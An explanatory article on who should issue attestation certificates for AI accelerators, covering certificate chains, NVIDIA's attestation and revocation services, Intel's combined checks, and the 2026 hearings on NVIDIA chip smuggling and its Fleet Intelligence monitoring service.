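# Who should issue attestation certificates for AI accelerators and clusters

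## What an attestation certificate proves and what its issuer does

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best-known kind is the graphics processor (GPU) used in AI data centres. Some recent accelerators can sign statements about which chip they are, which firmware they have loaded (the low-level software that starts and runs the chip), and how their security settings stand. Such a statement, made so that an outsider can check it, is called an attestation. The outsider has usually never seen the chip and has only data received over a network. To believe that data, the outsider needs a certificate, a second signed statement in which an organisation vouches that the key used to sign the attestation belongs to a genuine device. The organisation that signs the certificate is called the issuer, or certificate authority, and for accelerators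 it is usually the manufacturer.

Attestation matters to AI governance because people outside an AI company have few ways to check what it says about its computers. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) argued that outsiders are often ill-equipped to judge whether a developer acts on its stated principles. It called for "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements whose truth can be assessed using evidence and argument. One of its ten recommendations was for hardware security features in AI accelerators. At that time, secure enclaves, which shield code and data from the rest of a machine, existed only on general-purpose hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes such protection on NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU, but still lists governance-grade use on accelerators as a matter for research and development. According to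 *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), accelerators are convenient to check because frontier developers need large numbers of them and the supply chain is highly concentrated.

### How a certificate ties a key to a chip

A digital signature uses two numbers that a computer generates together, a private key *sk* and a public key *pk*. The holder of the private key computes a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*) from a message *m*. Anyone with the public key can then run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which returns true only if the signer used the matching private key on exactly that message. Nobody knows a practical way to produce a valid signature without *sk*. An accelerator that attests holds a private key unique to that chip, called its device identity key.

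A valid signature shows that the holder of *sk* signed *m*, but not who or what the holder is. Someone can use a laptop to generate a key pair in a moment and sign a message that claims to come from a GPU. To tie a key to a device, a certificate's issuer uses its own private key to sign a statement that public key *pk* belongs to that particular device. The standard account is *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), published as RFC 9334 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes the internet's technical specifications. It gives the example of a manufacturer's certificate for a public key whose private half exists only inside the device's hardware.

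To check the issuer's signature, a checker needs the issuer's public key. A second certificate may confirm that key, and a third may confirm the key that signed the second, until the series, called a certificate chain, reaches a root key that the checker trusts without further proof. NVIDIA's documentation for switch trays (the networking units of a server rack) describes a typical chain. A root authority certifies itself and an intermediate authority, the intermediate certifies authorities at the provisioning facilities, and those facilities certify the individual devices. This lets the root key stay locked away while the facilities use their own keys for daily signing, and a checker who stores one root key can check every device below it.

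If the issuer did its work properly, the certificate proves that a certain private key sits inside a certain genuine chip. It does not prove who owns the chip. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network. A rule that admits every healthy laptop from one manufacturer would also admit other people's laptops. Similarly, a developer could show a valid attestation from an accelerator that belongs to someone else. A device certificate also does not show which other chips the accelerator works with, a question that *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed as open.

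Most of the work an issuer must do properly takes place in a factory. If the manufacturer generates the private key outside the chip and copies it in, anyone who steals a copy on the way can forge attestations. If the chip generates its own key, the private key never leaves the chip, but the issuer must still be sure that the public key it certifies came from that chip. Otherwise, an attacker could substitute a different public key and get a genuine certificate for a fake device. Birkholz and colleagues describe safeguards in use that range from protected areas within the silicon to a locked building with limited access. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026), a public-review draft from an industry standards body, likewise traces part of a machine's trustworthiness to design reviews, manufacturing audits and physical security. Cryptography can extend trust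 from the root key to the chip, but that trust depends first on what people did at the factory.

### One attestation, step by step

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a GPU in a developer's data centre is genuine and runs approved firmware. RFC 9334 names the roles in this check. The GPU is the *attester*. The issuer is an *endorser*, because it vouches for the GPU by issuing the certificate. A *reference value provider* supplies the reference values, which are measurements of approved firmware. A *verifier* checks the evidence the GPU sends, and the inspector, who acts on the results, is the *relying party*. The *verifier owner* sets the policy for judging evidence, and the *relying party owner* sets the policy for acting on results.

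The exchange then runs as follows.

1. The verifier generates a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted, and the inspector passes it to the GPU.
2. The GPU assembles its measurements. A measurement is typically a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the firmware changes. The measuring began when the chip started up: permanent code in the chip measured the next piece of software before starting it, that piece measured the one after, and so on up, so that no layer vouches for itself.
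3. The GPU signs the measurements together with the nonce. The signed package is the *evidence*, and it goes to the verifier by way of the inspector, along with the certificate chain.
4. The verifier confirms that the nonce is the one it sent. It follows the certificates up to a root key that it already holds, and makes sure that the issuer has revoked none of them, that is, withdrawn none before its expiry date. It checks the signature on the evidence. Finally it compares the measurements with the reference values: a measurement may have to equal a given value, fall within a range or appear on a list.
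5. The verifier signs a result, which may be a bare pass or fail or a fuller set of findings. The inspector checks the verifier's signature and decides what to do.

The nonce stops a developer from replaying an old attestation, but it limits only the age of the signature. If the verifier judges the evidence two seconds after sending the nonce, the signature is at most two seconds old. The measurement inside may be much older, since a chip that started three weeks ago may still be reporting the hash from that day. A verifier that trusts the chip to report the measurement's age at signing can require that this age, plus the time between sending the nonce and judging the evidence, stay below some limit. Even then, the firmware could change a moment later. Birkholz and colleagues accept this and aim only to narrow the interval to one the verifier can tolerate.

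In the sequence above, the inspector forwards the evidence to the verifier. RFC 9334 calls this the background-check model. It also describes a passport model, in which the device collects the signed result itself and shows it to anyone who asks. A developer that answers to customers, an auditor and a regulator could then use one result for all of them, but they would all be relying on the same verifier.

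The issuer does little in this sequence. It signed a certificate when the chip was made, perhaps years earlier, and has no part in the exchange unless it has to revoke something. The Trusted Computing Group breaks an attestation into three linked statements. The vendor of the chip's root of trust (the component on which all the other measurements depend) signs only the first, which describes that component. The device makes the other two. The root of trust signs a statement about the firmware that does the measuring, and this firmware signs a statement about the software above it. Each of these is only as trustworthy as the statement before it.

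### Five jobs under one name

Proposals for an "attestation authority" tend to conflate five jobs, including issuing certificates. RFC 9334 defines roles for three of them. It has no separate role for whoever signs firmware. It makes verifiers and relying parties responsible for checking revocation but names no role for reporting it.

| Job | What the holder does | Role in RFC 9334 | What goes wrong if the holder cheats or errs |
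|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying device identity | Signs certificates that tie public keys to genuine chips | Endorser | A fake device passes as a real one |
| Signing firmware | Approves the code that a chip's start-up process will accept | None | Genuine chips run harmful code |
| Publishing reference values | Lists the measurements of approved firmware | Reference value provider | Harmful firmware counts as approved, or sound firmware fails |
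| Judging evidence | Checks signatures and measurements against a policy, and signs a result | Verifier | A failure comes out as a pass |
| Reporting revocation | Announces which certificates no longer hold | None | Stolen keys keep working, or sound chips stop passing |

Signing firmware and publishing reference values are easy to confuse, since both amount to approving software. On the H100, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which summarises an earlier RAND report, the start-up process verifies that firmware is properly signed. The firmware signer therefore controls what can run on the chip, while the publisher of reference values controls what a remote checker will accept. A manufacturer might still let its chips start an old version with a known flaw when the reference values no longer include it. The terminology adds to the confusion, because the Trusted Computing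 Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), another public-review draft, uses "endorsements" for both reference values and identity certificates, whereas RFC 9334 keeps them apart.

A reference value is also only as good as the work behind it. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) says that a software hash becomes meaningful only once it is tied to something real, such as an audit. A match proves that the chip runs the listed version, but not that anyone has read that version's code. Whether someone has depends on who drew up the list.

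Suppose a manufacturer certifies its GPUs, signs their firmware and reports revoked certificates. An independent laboratory audits each firmware version and publishes reference values only for those that pass, and a regulator runs its own verifier. The manufacturer releases version 8, and a developer installs it before the laboratory has examined it. The GPU's certificate is valid and its evidence is accurate, but the regulator's verifier rejects the evidence because no reference value matches. The manufacturer is still the only party that can certify which chips are genuine, but it can no longer decide alone which firmware is acceptable. If it had also supplied the reference values and run the verifier, version 8 would have passed on the day of release.

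Real deployments already divide the work among companies to some extent. *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, by the security firm CENSUS, evaluated rented Google Cloud machines that combined Intel processors with NVIDIA H100s. Google operated the machines, while Intel's and NVIDIA's services verified the evidence. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, writing for Intel and NVIDIA, describe an Intel service that can return one signed token containing separate tokens for the processor and the GPU. Intel then signs the overall statement, even though another company made the GPU.

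The technology does not require one vendor to hold several roles. The Trusted Computing Group describes a common pattern in which one vendor is both endorser and verifier, and calls the combination "purely circumstantial" because the two roles do not normally interact directly. The IETF's architecture also leaves the choice of issuer open. Birkholz and colleagues call the way a verifier validates a device's signatures critical to security but leave it out of scope. According to the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, a later draft adds detail on endorsements and reference values, which had been outside the working group's charter. Formats are another obstacle, since organisations that divide these roles must be able to read one another's messages. A standard token for attestation claims appeared in 2025, but the references in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent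 evidence* (2026) show that the formats for verifiers' results were still drafts in May 2026.

### What "centralised" and "distributed" mean

With the jobs separated, the usual question of whether attestation should be centralised or distributed becomes two questions about each job: how many parties hold it, and do they gain from the result? "Centralised" and "distributed" properly describe only the number of parties, while "interested" and "independent" describe whether they gain.

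A single public body with nothing to sell and no stake in any developer would be a centralised but independent issuer. If five chip vendors each certify their own products, there are several issuers, but each has a stake in the result. For most purposes this isn't a distributed system, because the only issuer for any given chip is the vendor that sold it, and a checker who doubts that vendor's certificate gets no help from the other four. The relevant count is therefore the number of parties that certify the same device. It also matters whether each can act alone or all must agree.

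The count can also mislead because one signature can cover the work of several parties. The Trusted Computing Group describes devices whose parts come from several suppliers, each with its own signed list of values. The company that assembles the device may copy these values into one new list and sign only that list. Verifiers then don't need the suppliers' keys, but they have to trust the assembler to have copied the values correctly.

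Issuers' interests are harder to measure than their number, because those interests depend on what is being checked and for whom. A chip maker has a commercial reason to want its products accepted, and a cloud company has a reason to want its machines to look compliant. The Trusted Computing Group observes that collusion is less likely when the two are separate firms, but cloud providers increasingly make their own chips. If such a company also trains AI models, the issuer, the operator and the developer under inspection may all be the same firm. Everyone who relies on the result must also see the issuer as independent. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that, for international agreements, there may be no entity that all parties would trust with deep visibility into their AI programmes. A rival government could see a national agency as partial even if the agency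 had no commercial stake in its country's chip makers.

Judging evidence is also much easier to share among several parties than certifying identity. Given the same evidence, reference values, certificates and policy, two competent verifiers should reach the same verdict, and if they don't, someone can find out why. Certifying identity depends on knowing which key is physically inside which chip, and the manufacturer is best placed to observe this when the chip is made. Anyone who issues a certificate later, including an owner who certifies its own machines, must either rely on the manufacturer's word or find another way to establish which key the chip holds.

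## How to check a single accelerator today

An inspector who checks an NVIDIA GPU today depends on NVIDIA for at least four of the five jobs. NVIDIA certifies the chip's identity, signs its firmware, publishes the reference values and reports revoked certificates. Someone else can do the fifth job, judging the evidence, but only by comparing it with data that NVIDIA supplies.

These GPUs attest as part of confidential computing, a set of hardware protections for code and data in use, which NVIDIA introduced with the H100 generation. NVIDIA has published overviews of the design and some of the source code, but it keeps most of the system closed. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) therefore reconstructs the system from the outside, and much of what follows relies on that paper.

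### How researchers reconstructed the system

The team, from IBM Research and The Ohio State University, used a server with two AMD processors and eight H100 GPUs. They assigned one GPU to a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that the server's operator cannot read it. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel driver, the program an operating system uses to control the GPU, so the researchers added code to record the driver's exchanges with the chip. For NVIDIA's closed-source libraries, they loaded modified versions and watched the calls that passed through. They captured certificate chains and attestation reports by intercepting functions in the driver and in nvTrust, NVIDIA's published attestation software. They then compared their observations with NVIDIA's patents.

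Several small processors on the GPU handle start-up, keys and attestation. NVIDIA does not publish their firmware, so Gu and colleagues could observe only its inputs and outputs. They could not determine which processor signs attestations, because a talk at NVIDIA's developer conference named the Foundation Security Processor while the patents name another, called SEC2. They consider the difference unimportant for security, since users have to trust both processors anyway. That is reasonable for a customer who already trusts NVIDIA, but this method cannot give an inspector independent proof that the private key cannot leave the chip. Finding such proof would require access to the firmware and the silicon design.

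The researchers also acted as a hostile operator and read the H100's control registers from the host machine. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the locations returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values, and NVIDIA has not publicly documented what each register does. The leaks they found were in the traffic between the processor and the GPU, where some command metadata travels unencrypted, and they reported these to NVIDIA. Their H100 ran firmware version 96.00.61. In release notes for a newer driver, NVIDIA sets 96.00.D9 as the minimum for confidential mode on that chip, so some details may have changed since.

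### The key and its five certificates

During manufacturing, the device identity key goes into fuses on the chip, tiny switches that nobody can reset. According to Gu and colleagues, only SEC2 can read the key. An outsider cannot tell from the certificate whether the chip generated the key or a factory machine wrote it in.

The GPU signs its reports with an attestation key, which is separate from its identity key. At start-up, it derives the attestation key pair from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, then uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. If the measured firmware changes, the GPU derives a different attestation key, which does not match the old certificate.

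A verifier therefore needs five certificates to get from a report to NVIDIA's root key.

| Certificate | Whose key it certifies | Who signs it | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | This GPU's attestation key | This GPU's identity key | The GPU |
| Device identity | This GPU's identity key | NVIDIA's provisioner authority | The GPU |
| Provisioner | The authority that certifies individual GPUs | NVIDIA's model authority | The driver |
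| Model | The authority for a GPU model | NVIDIA's root authority | The driver |
| Root | NVIDIA's root authority | Itself | The driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy |

The verifier substitutes its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate in the last row because the driver runs on the machine under inspection. A developer who wanted a laptop to pass for an H100 could generate five key pairs, use them to sign a complete set of certificates, from a false root down to a false attestation key, and alter the driver to supply them. Every signature in this chain would be valid, so a verifier that accepted the driver's root certificate would accept the laptop. A verifier that used its own copy would find that NVIDIA never signed the false model certificate, and would reject the chain. The verifier can safely take the model and provisioner certificates from the driver, because any change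 to them would invalidate the signature from the level above.

These checks protect the inspector only if the verifier's copy of the root certificate is genuine. NVIDIA publishes its root and intermediate device certificates on a public website, and an inspector should fetch them over a connection that the developer does not control. The inspector then relies on NVIDIA both for certifying identity and for everything that happened at the factory before the certificate existed.

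### The signed report and the reference values

NVIDIA also signs firmware, which the GPU checks before it produces a report. When the chip starts, permanent code in the Foundation Security Processor authenticates that processor's firmware. On some boards a separate security chip, the external root of trust, checks it as well. The processor then verifies NVIDIA's signature on the first piece of code for the GPU's control processor, and that code verifies the next piece. If the scheme works as NVIDIA describes it, the GPU will not start firmware that an operator has altered.

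The report contains 64 records, each with a hash of some component or setting. It also contains a block of data that identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU board. The verifier checks the report's signature with the attestation certificate. It then uses the two version numbers to fetch two files of reference values from NVIDIA, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. Each file has its own certificate chain, and the verifier again supplies the root. Finally, the verifier compares each record with the allowed values in the files, and a single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

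NVIDIA's *Introduction* to this reference-value service lists what the records cover: the hardware configuration, the firmware, the state of the hardware after initialisation, some settings that change during operation, and the low-level code that the driver loads. The list does not include the AI model or the training program, so a GPU training a large model and an idle GPU can both match the records.

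NVIDIA generates the reference values in the same build process that produces the driver and the VBIOS, then signs the files and hosts them. This is efficient and rules out most transcription errors, but any fault in the build carries over to the values. If someone slipped harmful code into a release before the build, the reference values would describe the harmful version, and every GPU running it would match. An outside laboratory could set up a GPU itself and record and publish its measurements, but without the source code it would have trouble establishing what the measured firmware does, so the inspector ends up trusting NVIDIA for the reference values too.

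### The revocation service

The verifier also queries NVIDIA's revocation service about the certificates in the chain and those used to authenticate the reference values. The service uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), an internet standard, and returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown" for each certificate. It signs its responses with a key that NVIDIA has certified for this purpose.

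The sample answer in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* dates from September 2024 and is valid for 24 hours. If NVIDIA revoked a certificate one hour after giving such an answer, a verifier that reused its stored copy could accept the certificate for another 23 hours. A verifier can narrow this gap by requesting a new answer each time and including a nonce. The documentation's sample command omits the nonce and turns off the check of the answer's signature. This is adequate for testing the service, but if an inspector copied the command, an operator who controlled the network could send back a forged "good" answer.

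Revocation matters more for GPUs than for websites, whose certificates expire after a limited time. Intel (2026), whose attestation service relays NVIDIA's results, publishes a sample result in which the GPU's certificate chain expires on the last day of the year 9999, while the certificates behind the reference values expire in 2027. If a GPU's identity key leaks, waiting for its certificate to expire won't solve the problem, so the inspector depends on NVIDIA to learn of the leak, revoke the certificate and report the revocation correctly.

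### What NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service returns

The verifier in these steps can be NVIDIA's own Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). NVIDIA opened it in July 2023 for the H100 and, according to NVIDIA's *Releases*, added support for the next generation, Blackwell, in January 2025. A customer sends in a GPU's evidence and certificates. NRAS fetches the reference values, queries the revocation service, compares the evidence with the reference values and returns a signed result, called a token.

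The token has an overall part, with a single pass or fail, and a detailed part for each device in the request. In the current version, the details listed in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* include the GPU's model and unique identifier, its driver and VBIOS versions, and whether secure boot is on and debugging is off. They also include whether the nonce and measurements matched, and the status of each certificate chain. They don't include the GPU's owner or location. An inspector counting GPUs should compare the unique identifiers, because eight passes could come from one GPU attested eight times.

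Earlier versions of the token combined several of these findings in one entry, which was true only if the certificate chain was valid, belonged to NVIDIA, had not expired, contained no revoked certificate and matched the firmware in the report. The current version mostly separates them, so a relying party can see which check failed and apply its own rule. Some descriptions of the product are out of date. *GPU Claims* describes the architecture check as passing only for Ampere and Hopper, the two generations before Blackwell, but Intel's sample shows two Blackwell chips that passed it.

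When NRAS is the verifier, NVIDIA also judges the evidence, and it can change the verdict even if the evidence stays the same. NVIDIA puts the certificates for pre-release drivers on "certificate hold", a revocation status that marks them as provisional. Until December 2024, NRAS passed GPUs that ran such drivers. Since then it has failed them unless the customer asks for an exception. The stricter rule is probably better for most users, but a customer who read only the overall result and missed the release notes would have seen the same GPU pass one week and fail the next.

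### Checking without NVIDIA's verifier

NVIDIA also supplies a local verifier, software that makes the comparison on a machine of the user's choice. The user can then see the evidence, rerun the check and set the policy. The same parties still do the four other jobs. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* lists NVIDIA's reference-value and revocation services as key components of the local route. This seems inconsistent with NVIDIA's *Integration Options*, which describes local checking as having "zero network dependencies after setup" but, in the same table, rates its network dependency as "medium". A user could save the reference values and keep working offline, but saved answers about revocation quickly become outdated.

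NVIDIA offers a third route, Trust Outpost, for data centres with no outside connection. This software runs on the customer's premises and stores copies of the reference values and revocation answers, according to NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation*. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get the software. Under NVIDIA's product terms of September 2026, customers who pass stored data on to their own users must report revocations promptly, publish how often they refresh their copies and leave the data unaltered if they present it as NVIDIA's.

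| Job | NVIDIA's service (NRAS) | Local verifier | Trust Outpost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying device identity | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Signing firmware | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Publishing reference values | NVIDIA | NVIDIA, fetched online | NVIDIA, from stored copies |
| Judging evidence | NVIDIA | Whoever runs the verifier | The customer |
| Reporting revocation | NVIDIA | NVIDIA, asked online | NVIDIA, from stored copies |

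NVIDIA recommends its own service, NRAS, and labels it "Most Secure" in the title of *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. A company that fears intruders on its own servers does gain from a verifier that runs elsewhere, and according to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to NRAS, the service runs in a protected environment that produces its own attestation. But the ranking depends on the user trusting NVIDIA and doubting the machine, so a government that doubted NVIDIA would prefer to judge the evidence itself.

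The location of the local verifier would then matter a great deal. Gu and colleagues describe a verifier that runs inside the confidential virtual machine, next to the GPU. That suits a customer who rents the machine and distrusts the cloud company. In an inspection, however, the developer controls the virtual machine, so the inspector would have to trust the developer for the result of any verifier running there. The inspector should instead send a nonce, have the developer return the signed evidence, and run the verifier on their own computer.

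An inspector also needs permission to use the data. NVIDIA gave notice that from 15 August 2025 users of all three services would need access keys, and that it would slow down requests without them. The product terms require a paid licence for commercial use and allow free use for developing a product. A regulator's inspection is neither of these, so a regulator would do well to arrange access with NVIDIA beforehand. Under the same terms, a cloud company that builds on NVIDIA's attestation may not stop its customers from going to NVIDIA directly, so a customer who doubts the cloud company's result can ask NVIDIA for another.

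### When a second company joins the check

Intel Trust Authority, the service that Yeluri and colleagues described, involves a second company in checking an NVIDIA GPU. The service could already check Intel processors, and Intel worked with NVIDIA to add NVIDIA's GPUs. Intel recommends checking the processor and GPU together because a GPU alone is not a complete protected environment. The GPU receives its code and data from a confidential virtual machine on the processor, and someone who takes over that virtual machine can also defeat the GPU's protections.

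In the combined check, software in the virtual machine collects evidence from the Intel processor and, through NVIDIA's driver, from the GPU. Both sets of evidence go to Intel, which evaluates the processor's itself and forwards the GPU's to NVIDIA's NRAS. NRAS returns a token, and Intel checks the certificate behind the token's signature before signing the combined token.

A relying party could easily read too much into that signature. It means that Intel examined the processor's evidence itself, but for the GPU it means only that Intel received a genuine result from NVIDIA. Neither company repeats the other's work, so if NVIDIA wrongly passed a GPU, Intel's check would not catch the mistake. If NVIDIA's service, NRAS, is unavailable, Intel issues no token, even when nothing is wrong with the processor. A long delay can also outlast the nonce and force the customer to start again.

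Intel now offers an alternative in which its own verifier evaluates the GPU's evidence. This moves one of the five jobs away from NVIDIA's service. NVIDIA still supplies the reference values and revocation status, so the change mainly improves reliability, because Intel no longer has to wait for a live result from NVIDIA.

Other verifiers rely on NVIDIA similarly. NVIDIA instructs users of Trustee, a verifier program they run themselves, to configure it to send GPU evidence to NRAS. Companies are also working on a common format for combined results. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), with authors from Intel, NVIDIA and Microsoft, proposes one for Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. A shared format would make it easier to swap one verifier for another, but the new verifier would still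 trace the GPU's certificates to NVIDIA's root.

### Certificates from anyone else

According to NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)*, last updated in March 2026, every external root of trust, a separate security chip that guards start-up on some boards, carries certificates that lead to an NVIDIA root, and NVIDIA does not support attestation certificates from anyone else. This policy does not cover the identity key inside the GPU, so it does not ban a second certificate for that key.

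The GPU's certificate chain currently makes it hard to add a certificate from a second issuer. The GPU provides a single device identity certificate, signed by an NVIDIA authority, and NVIDIA's verifier checks that the chain leads to NVIDIA's root. If another organisation certified the same key, its certificate would have to reach the inspector by some other path, and the inspector would need a verifier that could check it.

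Two issuers can certify keys in one device, as they do in NVIDIA's network switch trays. Each tray contains a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security chip. According to NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates*, NVIDIA certifies the key that signs the tray's attestations, while the TPM's manufacturer certifies a separate decryption-only key used to prove possession of the TPM. An inspector could therefore rely on the manufacturer to confirm that the TPM is genuine, but would still rely on NVIDIA alone to certify the attestation key.

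### Accelerators from other manufacturers

A verifier that holds NVIDIA's root certificate can use it to check only NVIDIA's chips. For an accelerator from AMD, Google, Amazon or Huawei, an inspector would have to work out again who does each of the five jobs, starting with whether the chip has an identity key and who certified it. Google and Amazon design accelerators for their own clouds, so the issuer and the operator could be the same company.

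Earlier research gives some idea of how much depends on the manufacturer's cooperation. Gu and colleagues recount that Graviton, a 2018 design for confidential computing on GPUs, required changes to the chip's command processor. Graviton's designers could test it only in emulation because NVIDIA's GPUs are proprietary. SAGE, a 2023 system, avoided hardware changes by having a protected program on an Intel processor check the GPU using software. Researchers could more easily adapt the hardware of other kinds of AI chip.

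## What follows from leaving certification with the manufacturer

The simplest course is to let manufacturers go on issuing the certificates, because nobody can check an accelerator today without its maker's help. At the factory, NVIDIA can see which key goes into which chip. A laboratory certifying a finished GPU later could send it a nonce and get a valid signature back, but an imitation with its own key would pass the same test. To tell the two apart, the laboratory would need NVIDIA to confirm which key was genuine, so its certificate would mostly repeat NVIDIA's.

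The manufacturer also has to sign the firmware, whoever issues the certificates. On NVIDIA's GPUs, this includes the firmware of the small processor that reads the identity key. NVIDIA could therefore deceive an inspector without forging a certificate. It could sign firmware that reports false measurements, and a genuine chip would sign the false report with its genuine key. An independent issuer could not prevent this, so the inspector would have to trust both NVIDIA and the issuer. This is the best argument for leaving certification with the manufacturer, and people who want an independent issuer because the manufacturer might lie will find it hard to answer. It is weaker against people who worry about failures that affect only certificates, such as a mistake at a provisioning facility or a revocation under political pressure.

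Having a single issuer also keeps checking simple, because one root certificate covers every NVIDIA GPU and NVIDIA already runs the services behind it. A new authority would need money, staff, secure premises and probably NVIDIA's permission to enter the factory before it could certify anything. That is a real drawback, but governments do bring in outsiders when they think it worthwhile. In January 2026, Newsday reported, the Commerce Department opened the way for sales of NVIDIA's H200 to China on condition that a third party reviewed the chips before export.

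### The interest in sales

NVIDIA's interest in selling chips is only a weak reason to doubt it as an issuer of identity certificates. It gains nothing by certifying a fake GPU, since every fake could replace a sale and a customer who found one would suspect the rest. Its conflict of interest begins after the sale. If a GPU sold to a company in Malaysia turns up in Shanghai, NVIDIA could lose a customer by reporting it honestly, and the report could give lawmakers a reason for tighter controls. NVIDIA would also lose business if it revoked a large buyer's certificates.

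NVIDIA has fought such controls. *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) describes how Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, lobbied President Trump and Republican senators to allow sales of advanced chips to China. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, NVIDIA also belonged to an industry group that called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require some customers to install software that can track the location of its processors. The technology may have matured in the meantime, but outsiders cannot easily judge this because the manufacturer knows best what its chips can do.

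A dispute over Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, shows that a seller's own count of its chips can leave their location in dispute. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the nonprofit C4ADS linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to Megaspeed, and that American and Singaporean authorities have investigated the company for more than a year over suspected diversion of chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. NVIDIA's CEO, Jensen Huang, said that NVIDIA had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the GPUs. Senator Elizabeth Warren rejected that claim at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, saying that the chips were reportedly turning up in Shanghai (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). An outsider could begin to settle the matter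 with a list of the chips' unique identifiers and fresh signed evidence from each chip, but Huang's statement provides neither.

The hearing was the last of three that week. Huang met House committees behind closed doors on 1 December, and NVIDIA's general counsel, Tim Teter, followed on 2 December. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) quotes Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accusing Huang of "willful blindness". Mast also compared NVIDIA's compliance controls to those of a maker of video game chips. Lawmakers said Teter had contradicted Huang.

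Huang publicly conceded on 3 December that smugglers had taken computers with NVIDIA chips into China, but denied that NVIDIA had knowingly diverted any. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports him saying that NVIDIA had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed and was still investigating. He also said that Teter had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some shipment inspections were blocked. Huang acknowledged that he had not told NVIDIA's board or the government about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. He said he did not believe she was a spy and denied giving her sensitive information.

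These accusations concerned buyers and shipments, not false certificates, so they do little to weaken the case for NVIDIA certifying a chip's identity, but more to weaken the case for it reporting what happens to the chip later. Huang said the smuggled chips had come from "our customers' customers' customer". If so, soon after a chip leaves the factory, NVIDIA no longer has the knowledge that makes it a good issuer. Press reports about the conclusions of US intelligence officials, not NVIDIA's own checks, caused the scandal, which weakens any argument that scandal and legal penalties give NVIDIA a strong reason to investigate.

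### How Fleet Intelligence works

NVIDIA's main technical response to smuggling is Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA announced it in December 2025 as a maintenance tool, an "opt-in, customer-installed service" that would help operators spot overheating, power spikes and failing parts. In May 2026, NVIDIA made the service generally available for free and published a technical description.

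An operator installs a program called an agent on each server that contains GPUs. The agent collects telemetry, which is a continuous record of power, temperature, utilisation, memory bandwidth and errors from the server, its GPUs, the NVLink connections between GPUs, and the network. The agent can read the machine's settings but cannot change them, and NVIDIA publishes its source code so that operators can see what it collects. The agent sends the telemetry to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs, where the operator views the results on a dashboard. NVIDIA also keeps anonymous fault data from all its customers and plans to use it to predict failures.

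The service also has the GPUs attest once a day or on demand. The agent sends the GPUs' evidence to NRAS, which returns a pass or fail to Fleet Intelligence. NVIDIA therefore does all five attestation jobs and keeps the record of the results.

Fleet Intelligence supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but offers attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. A Hopper GPU such as the H100 can attest to NRAS directly, so the limitation is in the service rather than the chip. In its description of the service, NVIDIA does not explain why Hopper attestation is missing.

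The difference matters greatly to an auditor. An operator could ship 1,000 H100s to another country and run an altered agent that still reported them as present, which would not be hard to write because the agent's source code is public. With 1,000 Blackwell chips, the operator could still fake temperature readings but not the signatures. According to Tom's Hardware, C4ADS traced A100s and H100s along smuggling routes in the region. The H100 gets only unsigned monitoring, and the A100, from the generation before Hopper, is not supported.

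Signed evidence does not establish location either. In May 2026, NVIDIA described a dashboard that groups machines into "compute zones", each covering machines enrolled at one physical or cloud location, but it included no method of measuring where a machine is. In December 2025, an NVIDIA official described a feature that would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with NVIDIA's servers, TRT World reported. When NVIDIA announced its new requirement a year later, it gave no timetable and did not explain how audits would establish location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

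### From optional tool to condition of business

NVIDIA made Fleet Intelligence compulsory in steps. In 2026, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official NVIDIA Cloud Partners, a status that brings NVIDIA's public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips. Tom's Hardware, relaying the report, noted that enrolment was still voluntary for everyone else and that NVIDIA did not automatically receive location data from every user.

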